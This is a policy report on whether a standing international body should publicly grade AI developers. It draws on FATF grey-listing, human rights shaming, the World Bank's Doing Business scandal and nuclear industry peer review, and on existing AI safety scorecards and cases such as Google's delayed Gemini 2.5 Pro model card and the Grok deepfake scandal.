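The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it began publicly naming countries in 2000. Its standards are 40 non-binding recommendations on matters such as how banks verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FATF counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network.

FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, a form of peer review. Experts from other countries read the laws of the country under review, then visit to see whether its police, courts and banks apply them. They discuss a draft with the government and sometimes revise it, and the full membership debates the report before FATF publishes it. The experts give the country one of four grades for its compliance with each recommendation. They also grade 11 practical results, such as whether prosecutors convict money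 launderers, because a country can pass good laws without applying them. FATF puts more weight on results in its current round of evaluations. It adopted that round's first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025.

A country with poor grades normally has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, the government makes a high-level political commitment to complete it, and FATF adds the country to the grey list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The black list is for countries with serious gaps that are not working with FATF to close them. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains that FATF asks all countries to check dealings with blacklisted countries more carefully and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. In October 2026 it called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea,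 and for extra checks but no countermeasures on Myanmar.

To leave the grey list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and that the government has the will and the means to sustain them. After that, the members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, reported that the country still had to get through the visit. Monaco was still on the list in mid-October, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed it, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries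 From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). At the same meeting FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. A list is easier to defend as a spur to reform when countries regularly leave it.

When listing requires consensus, an accused country's allies can object, which makes a false accusation less likely but also protects countries with powerful allies. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to Ukraine's requests to put Russia on the black list. Most countries on the grey list have been developing countries with few officials to carry out the reforms. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries with larger financial sectors and to give the poorest countries two years to improve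 before they can be listed.

### What banks do when FATF lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) believes that publicly identifying countries, or even the prospect of it, encourages them to improve quickly. But it has no sanctions of its own and depends on banks, as Zerden (2022) points out in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of political scientist Julia Morse's book on FATF's lists.

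Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. Banks risk heavy fines at home if they handle criminal money, and investigating every foreign customer is expensive, so they can use the list as a rough guide to risk. They can then add checks, raise fees or end relationships with banks in a listed country. Regulators encourage this. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to consider FATF's stance when they review their policies. According to Morse, market enforcement works when investors trust the assessor and the listed countries compete for capital.

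In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how much grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country. They used quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and their main analysis covered 81 countries, 28 of which had spent time on the grey list. Grey-listed countries often have other troubles that would deter investors anyway. To account for these, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables, built from exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and many other measures. They used a statistical method called lasso to select the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing, then estimated the effect of grey-listing after controlling for them.

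They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around a grey-listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Only about a quarter of emerging countries had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate covers three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, and it drops to 4.8% of GDP with only one quarter on either side. Grey-listings made up less than 1% of the observations, so the result depends on a small number of cases.

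In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the listing from that of bad news leaked during the evaluation, they also looked for a sudden break on the day of the announcement and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After FATF removed a country from its list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of what they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

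Other researchers doubt that listing has any general effect. Morse found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15%, but missing data left only ten listed countries in that sample. A later reanalysis of 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed found a fall of less than 3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It also found no clear loss of direct investment or World Bank aid. This is probably because banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk reports on individual customers, so they learn little from one more list.

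Grey-listing probably costs many countries something, though much less than 7.6% of GDP. Governments still act as if the danger were certain, hiring consultants before an evaluation and changing their laws to stay off the list. Fear of exposure can thus produce reform even where the penalty is small. A standing body should not rely on that fear with AI developers, because their finance departments can work out what a bad grade cost them.

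Lost investment also does not prove that a country has less money laundering, as Lagarda and Verastegui point out. Some of the harm falls on bystanders. An analysis in Just Security describes how, after a grey-listing, donors and banks classify whole African countries as high-risk and slow or stop payments, including money for civil society. Reimer (2024), in *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards*, gathers evidence that some governments abuse the standards themselves. A law against terrorist financing, for instance, can give officials an excuse to harass charities they dislike. A standard on AI safety could likewise give a government an excuse to shut down an independent research group.

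### Shaming governments over human rights and trafficking

Human rights campaigners have used public exposure for decades, without a market to enforce it. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded criticism from Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights, and how each government behaved afterwards.

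Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but they rarely stopped killing or torturing people. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in torture the following year, on a scale from 0 to 2. After correction for the critics' choice of targets, each additional source was also associated with a fall of about 0.12 in abuses of political rights, on a scale from 0 to 6. Both changes are small, and the second is only weakly significant.

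Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. A president can pass an election law but may not control every police station, and some rulers used violence to cancel out the effect of elections they had agreed to hold. An AI developer with a bad grade has similar options. It could publish a safety policy within a week and save money by cutting tests that nobody grades.

Her data also show how selective the critics were. In 2000, 11 countries had the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them were among the ten targets of Amnesty's most intense campaigns. The ten also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Amnesty may have had good reasons, such as a better chance of influencing open societies, but a government that wants to dismiss a criticism can point to a worse offender that the critics ignored.

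*Shame on You* (Franklin, 2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after human rights criticism. Snyder (2019) reviewed the wider research and judged the findings mixed and the theory behind shaming even weaker.

Regular grades have a better record than scattered criticism. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report grading other governments' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list just above Tier 3. The share of countries that had made trafficking a crime rose from under 10% when the reports began to about 70% a little over a decade later.

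Kelley and Simmons tested whether the report contributed to this. In their data from 2000 to 2011, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as one outside it. Countries on the watch list were also more likely to act. The State Department does not seem to have picked countries that were about to change their laws anyway, since the monitored ones tended to have worse trafficking and weaker civil liberties. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that the statistics cannot prove cause and effect. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. A UN protocol adopted in 2000 already required its parties to criminalise trafficking, so the report may have worked so well partly because it supported a binding rule.

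Publicly grading governments may work by rousing voters and campaigners, embarrassing the officials responsible, and prompting investors or other outsiders to react. Leaked diplomatic cables support the point about embarrassment. Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* describes an analysis of more than 8,500 cables and 90 interviews that found governments cared a great deal about which countries they were ranked alongside. One French official asked in disbelief, "You're telling me that France could easily be in Tier Two, with Nigeria?"

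Whether shaming works also depends on the relationship between critic and target. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that shaming an adversary is easy and even popular for leaders, but often backfires. Criticism from a friend works better, but leaders avoid it because they have a relationship to lose. According to her argument in UChicago News' *When does shaming work?*, shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to help. In Public Seminar, she gives the example of American senator Ted Cruz, who proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy after the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded that the American embassy's address should become "Snowden Street".

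If the American government called a Chinese AI developer irresponsible, many Chinese readers would probably see this as an attack on China and defend the company. The same accusation from one of China's partners would be harder to dismiss, but that partner would risk the most by making it. A standing body can reduce that risk by issuing grades in the name of its whole membership and publishing the grades of American and Chinese developers on the same day.

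### How the Doing Business ranking lost its credibility

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report on how easily a company could get a permit, register property or pay taxes. It eventually ranked about 190 economies. Governments changed laws to improve their ranking, and some gave their officials a target rank.

In the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, China came 78th, the same place as the year before. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. Without the changes, China would have come 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied pressing staff to manipulate the data. By 2021 she headed the IMF, whose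 board kept her in office. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank abandoned the ranking in September 2021.

A few altered figures damaged the credibility of the whole table because readers could no longer know which other ranks the staff had adjusted, even though a difference of seven places would have mattered little to most investors. The Bank had created two conflicts of interest for itself by grading the governments that owned it and selling some of them advice on how to improve their business rules. An AI body that took most of its budget from a handful of countries or developers would be just as exposed to conflicts of interest.

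Publishing the raw data and the calculation would have helped, because any economist could then have worked out China's rank independently. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, publishes both and gives countries no overall rank. That removes much of the temptation to cheat to move up a few places, but it probably also removes some of the competitive pressure.

### Grades that only executives see

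The American nuclear industry grades its plants but doesn't publish the grades. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks watching how a plant's staff work. INPO then gives its report to the plant's owner and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It also raises the owner's insurance bill, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

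Privacy makes staff more willing to show visitors what goes wrong. Nuclear executives also have a strong reason to care about a careless colleague, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. At a typical American reactor, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This decline cannot all be credited to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its supervision over the same years.

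At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, private criticism had its greatest effect after a regulator with legal power had acted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988.

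After Chernobyl, nuclear operators worldwide founded a similar body in 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose reviews are also confidential. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, its reviewers mostly examined how people ran a plant and paid much less attention to whether the design could survive an extreme event such as a very large tsunami. Outsiders who might have noticed this gap could not read the reports.

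AI developers would find this model harder to copy because they compete for the same customers and staff. In the 1980s most American nuclear companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by admitting a weakness to one another. But a standing body could borrow part of the method by first showing its findings only to the developer's board and setting a date to publish them if the developer has not fixed the problem by then. FATF's year of observation before listing works in much the same way.

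### When exposure deters

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the threat of exposure is enough to deter a company. Suppose the company gains 10 units by skipping a safety test, perhaps because it can release a model a month earlier, but loses 20 in sales and investment if the body finds out and publishes.

At a 40% chance of exposure, the expected cost of skipping the test is 8 (40% of 20), so a company that cares only about money skips it. At 50%, skipping the test and running it have the same expected cost. At 60%, the expected cost of skipping rises to 12, so the company runs the test.

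| Situation | Gain from skipping | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected cost | Does the company run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40% | 20 | 8 | No |
| Better detection | 10 | 60% | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Buyers and insurers react | 10 | 40% | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Better detection, but a closer race | 15 | 60% | 20 | 12 | No |

If two reviewers check the same release independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing a missing test, the chance that at least one notices it is 64%. In practice, reviewers would often rely on the same documents and miss the same things, so the real figure would be lower.

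The body could also increase the loss a company suffers from exposure without improving detection. In the table's third row, a government customer cancels a contract worth 5 and an insurer adds 5 to the company's premiums, which raises the loss to 30. Neither needs an order from the standing body. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage a badly tested model causes has its own reason to read the list, much as banks read FATF's lists because they fear fines.

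The last row shows how competition can weaken deterrence. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a month's lead may be worth 15, and exposure that used to deter no longer does. Deterrence would then require a 75% chance of detection or a stronger reaction from customers.

False accusations are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose the body detects more violations by working hastily, so that it exposes 60% of companies that skip the test but also 15% of those that run it. If exposure means a loss of 20, a company that runs the test has an expected loss of 3, and one that skips it has an expected loss of 12. Skipping the test therefore adds 9 to the expected loss but brings a gain of 10, so the company is better off skipping it. Hearing the accused protects innocent companies and also supports deterrence, because companies have less reason to run the test if they may be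 listed anyway.

A listed company's incentive to reform depends on how much of its losses it can recover by getting off the list. For example, a company that lost 20 and would recover half of it will spend up to 10 on reform, but it will spend nothing if its customers will never return. Since grey-listed countries seem to recover only 40% to 70% of their lost inflows, a standing body should announce removals as prominently as listings and ask large buyers and insurers to say in advance what they will restore.

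## What public exposure has done to AI companies

No intergovernmental body grades AI developers by name, so the evidence on how developers react to exposure comes from the work of nonprofits, universities, journalists and members of parliament. These outsiders have been fairly successful at getting companies to publish documents, but much less successful at getting them to change how they build or release models.

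### What companies promised at Seoul

The clearest international standard for a developer is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. If they cannot keep a model below those thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy it. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in their risk assessments. Each company was to publish a safety framework setting this out by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

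Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by a given date, but checking whether a risk was "intolerable" is much harder because each company sets its own thresholds. The text also doesn't assign anyone to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, finds that self-reporting is the only form of accountability in voluntary commitments like these.

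Outside groups have tracked which signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed that 12 of the 20 had published one by late 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that a public deadline helps. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise. By the summer of 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a full framework, after more than a year on such lists.

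A published framework may also commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so outsiders could not tell later whether they had kept their word.

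### The scorecards

Three projects grade the companies more broadly. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, partly through a voluntary survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in each of six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms, and the institute averages their grades. In a summary of the July 2026 edition, the institute describes its aim as "reputational pressure".

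The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, grades companies only on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of their training data to their largest government contracts. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last, at 14.

The third project was a single study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), of the eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a point only where the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to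 83% for OpenAI.

The table shows how the nine companies in the July 2026 safety index did on all three.

| Company | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Transparency index, 2025 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Down 5 points | 80% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Down 14 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Down 6 (Google) | 77% (Google) |
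| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Down 29 | 67% |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Not scored | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | 26 in its first year | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 14 in its first year | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | 32 in its first year | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Down 37 | Did not sign |

Small changes in the safety index may mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The safety index and the transparency score also measure different things. Meta rose in the safety index a few months after its transparency score had halved. Both results may be right, since a company can write a fuller safety policy while disclosing less about its training data.

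A company's overall grade may not show that it has weakened a safety pledge. The July index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to certain red lines. These pledges are close to the strongest of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place because the pledge is only a small part of what the index grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

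The transparency index has the longest record, but its trend is hard to interpret. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to file reports, and the average company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several stricter, so a company that changed nothing could have lost points. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to file a report, but only 30% did a year later.

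### Google and the late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world. It did not publish a model card with the release, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card at the full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users.

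*Fortune* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google would not say whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model. Google published a short model card a week later and a 17-page version on 28 April. The longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google had promised a card before *Fortune*'s article appeared, so the coverage at most made it come sooner.

The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, was well placed to judge Google's compliance. In July a parliamentarian asked for its assessment. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was in discussions with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest safety framework but did not say whether Google had complied.

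On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. News reports counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, many of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked for three things:

- a definition of deployment that covers any model the public can use
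- a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- the names of the governments and other outsiders that test each model, and the dates of their tests

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background note by PauseAI, says that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders take part. The commitments do not require a safety report on the day of release, so Google could defend the delay, but its five months of silence about who had tested the model are much harder to reconcile with the text.

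Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that it had given the model to UK AISI only after releasing it. Reporters had failed to get this information in April. The disclosure was also embarrassing, because a government test that starts after release cannot affect the decision to release. But Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quotes nothing from Google accepting any of the three demands.

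The campaigners chose Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. A grader that covered every company would have had to criticise all three.

### Grok and the regulators

The Grok scandal involved worse conduct and brought in regulators almost at once. From late December 2025, users of the social network X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, digitally undress people in photographs, including children. A few weeks earlier, xAI had received a D in the safety index and tied for last in the transparency index. Neither result was about this failure, but xAI and the public could already see from them that the company's safeguards were poor or unknown.

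X first responded by warning users, in a statement at the start of January, that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics said merely meant that people had to pay to commit the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. On 14 January X said it had blocked all users from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

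While X faced only publicity, it warned its users but did not change the product. It made both product changes after a regulator had set a deadline, and the stricter one followed two national blocks and the threat of a very large fine. This order suggests that legal pressure was the main cause of the changes, although X also had advertisers and app stores to worry about. Still, the regulators moved so fast because the press and the victims had drawn so much attention to the images. Publicity seems to have mattered mainly because it brought in people who had power over X.

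Legal pressure did not fully solve the problem either. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

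The regulator could also get regular information. By October, X had given Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom found that X had improved but was still seriously concerned, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Yet xAI, part of the same business group, had not filed a report for the transparency index, so the researchers had to work out its practices from public sources.

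### The Hiroshima questionnaire

An official reporting system for AI developers already exists, but it does not grade them. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework through which any developer can describe how it follows the code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the framework the first international one for voluntary public reporting of this kind and counts at least 20 developers that have filed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT.

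The questionnaire covers how a company identifies, measures and manages risks, protects its models and data, handles incidents and governs itself. It also covers labels for AI-generated content, safety research and work for the public benefit. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, where anyone can compare them.

Nobody independently checks whether the companies' answers are true. A company can say that outside experts test its models before release without naming the experts or showing their results. The questions also allow general answers, so a reader may learn that a company has a process but not whether it has ever delayed a model.

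As far as the public record shows, the OECD does not publish a list of developers that have failed to file reports. It could not easily do so, because the framework has no fixed membership. Readers who want to know which companies are missing need their own list to check against. An official body could fix this with little effort by naming the companies it expects to hear from, along with its criteria for choosing them, and printing "no report received" beside those that do not file. This would create a little public exposure without requiring anyone to judge the answers.

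### Did exposure cause the changes?

New laws are the main alternative explanation for the improvements. The institute behind the safety index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta may have risen from a D to a D+ more because it was preparing to comply with these laws than because of its previous grade.

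Comparing previously graded companies with newcomers doesn't settle whether grading makes companies disclose more. In the 2025 transparency index, the nine companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024 averaged about 49, while the four newcomers averaged about 22. Being graded may explain the gap, but three of the nine, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which often ask suppliers for this kind of information. Without those three, the average drops to about 35, and the rest of the gap may come from differences that existed before anyone graded the companies.

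Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five largest American developers in the index, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, exposure keeps companies that care about their reputation from scoring very low. It did not have this effect on xAI, Mistral or Midjourney, which averaged 15. Stanford University (2025) draws the related conclusion that a company's own priorities explain its transparency better than any incentive common to the industry.

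Companies can also raise a score without becoming safer. Those that prepared their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher, partly because of the effort they put in. In 2024 several earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, which was useful for outsiders to know but involved no change in what the companies did.

Companies can also stop cooperating, and the fall in filed reports from 74% to 30% suggests some did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that hostile coverage of safety incidents could lead developers to obscure important information and outside assessors to soften their conclusions. A grader should therefore publish how many companies answered its questions each year alongside their scores. If scores rise while fewer companies answer, the grader may no longer be seeing the worst conduct.

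The scorecards may have had their most lasting effect on legislators. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU drew on the 2023 transparency index for the AI Act's requirements on general-purpose models, and a bill in the US Congress also drew on it. When scorecards lead to laws, they can change how companies behave even if those companies ignored their grades.

### Objections to the graders

Companies have often argued that a standard did not apply to a particular model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments support this argument, since they define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own o3 outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests. Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" is weaker, because the company had announced that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful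 margins", and the commitments contain no exception for experimental models that anyone can use.

Graders who rely on public evidence can also mistake secrecy for neglect. A company may guard its model weights well and say nothing about it because a description would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof. They reply that the promises were public, that companies control what they disclose, and that at least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weight security. This is a fair reply to a company that discloses nothing, but the score still measures disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected.

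Sometimes a company and a grader read the same promise differently. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this under information sharing because they thought the promise meant sharing more than what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. The graders' readings seem reasonable in both cases, but the White House had never defined the terms, so the companies learned the grading criteria only after they had been graded.

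Graders also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Readers can find this error because the study published every score. The safety index, however, keeps its seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, which protects the reviewers from pressure but prevents a company from seeing whether one harsh reviewer lowered its average.

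A more general complaint is that graders hold a young industry to the standards of old ones. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But they also calculate that a company that adopted its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This answers the complaint well, because it compares companies only with what others in the same industry have already promised to do.

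### What an official grader would add

An official international grader could settle what the promises mean before anyone is accused of breaking them. If governments and companies had agreed in advance that a model is deployed once the public can use it, Google could not have relied on calling its model "experimental". Companies would also find it harder to dismiss an official finding as the work of campaigners, and governments could cite it more easily when buying AI systems.

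Better access to models is less certain for an international grader. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access. Official status alone evidently does not secure access. An international grader would do better if national safety institutes shared their findings, but each institute would need its developers' permission or a law letting it share without permission.

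A grader that relies on developers for access has a reason not to embarrass them, as would the panel that Suleyman and colleagues proposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same pressure on outside assessors, and governments can face it too. The British minister who declined to say whether Google had kept its word spoke for the department that runs the UK institute, which needs Google's cooperation to test the company's models. Her caution may have had other causes.

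Governments could also retaliate against an intergovernmental body that gave their companies failing grades. The three companies that failed the July 2026 safety index were American, Chinese and French, all from permanent members of the UN Security Council. A nonprofit can publish such results and lose little, but if an intergovernmental body did so, any of the three governments could cut its contribution or tell its companies to stop answering questions.

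A standing body could start reducing these risks by keeping a public register of dates. For each frontier model, it would record when the public first got access, when the developer published a safety report, and which outsiders tested the model and when. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have listed public access on 25 March, the first report on 16 April, and the UK institute's test as after release. Google could have corrected a wrong date but disputed little else. A developer could still publish an empty report on time, so nonprofits and universities would have to keep grading the reports' contents.

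## Who belongs, who pays, and which functions one body can combine

A register of release dates is useful only if somebody keeps it for years under the same rules. The international AI summits have never had an office to do that kind of work, and each host has largely set a new agenda.

### Four summits and their signatories

The UK devoted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to safety. Signatories of the summit's declaration warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Carnegie Endowment thought the UK was wise to invite China, because wider participation can ease the rivalry that leads governments to set up competing forums.

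South Korea, which hosted the second summit with the UK, gave innovation and inclusion the same weight as safety. France called the third summit the AI Action Summit and focused on access, jobs and energy use. The US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation there, and the United States did not sign the final statement. The UK did not sign either, but for nearly the opposite reason. It complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance.

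India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and made sharing the benefits of AI its main subject. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the United States signed the declaration this time, along with China and 84 other countries, but that the text contains no concrete commitments. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, lists the declaration's seven themes. Only one, "secure and trusted AI", is mainly about safety.

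| Summit | Main subject | Countries that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier models | 28 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 leaders; 27 countries' ministers | Signed both texts | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs and energy use | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | 92 by March 2026 | Signed | Signed |

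The number of signatories more than tripled while safety went from being the only subject to one of seven themes. A less demanding text is easier to sign, but many of the new signatories also had other priorities, such as affordable computing power. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could change the agenda again.

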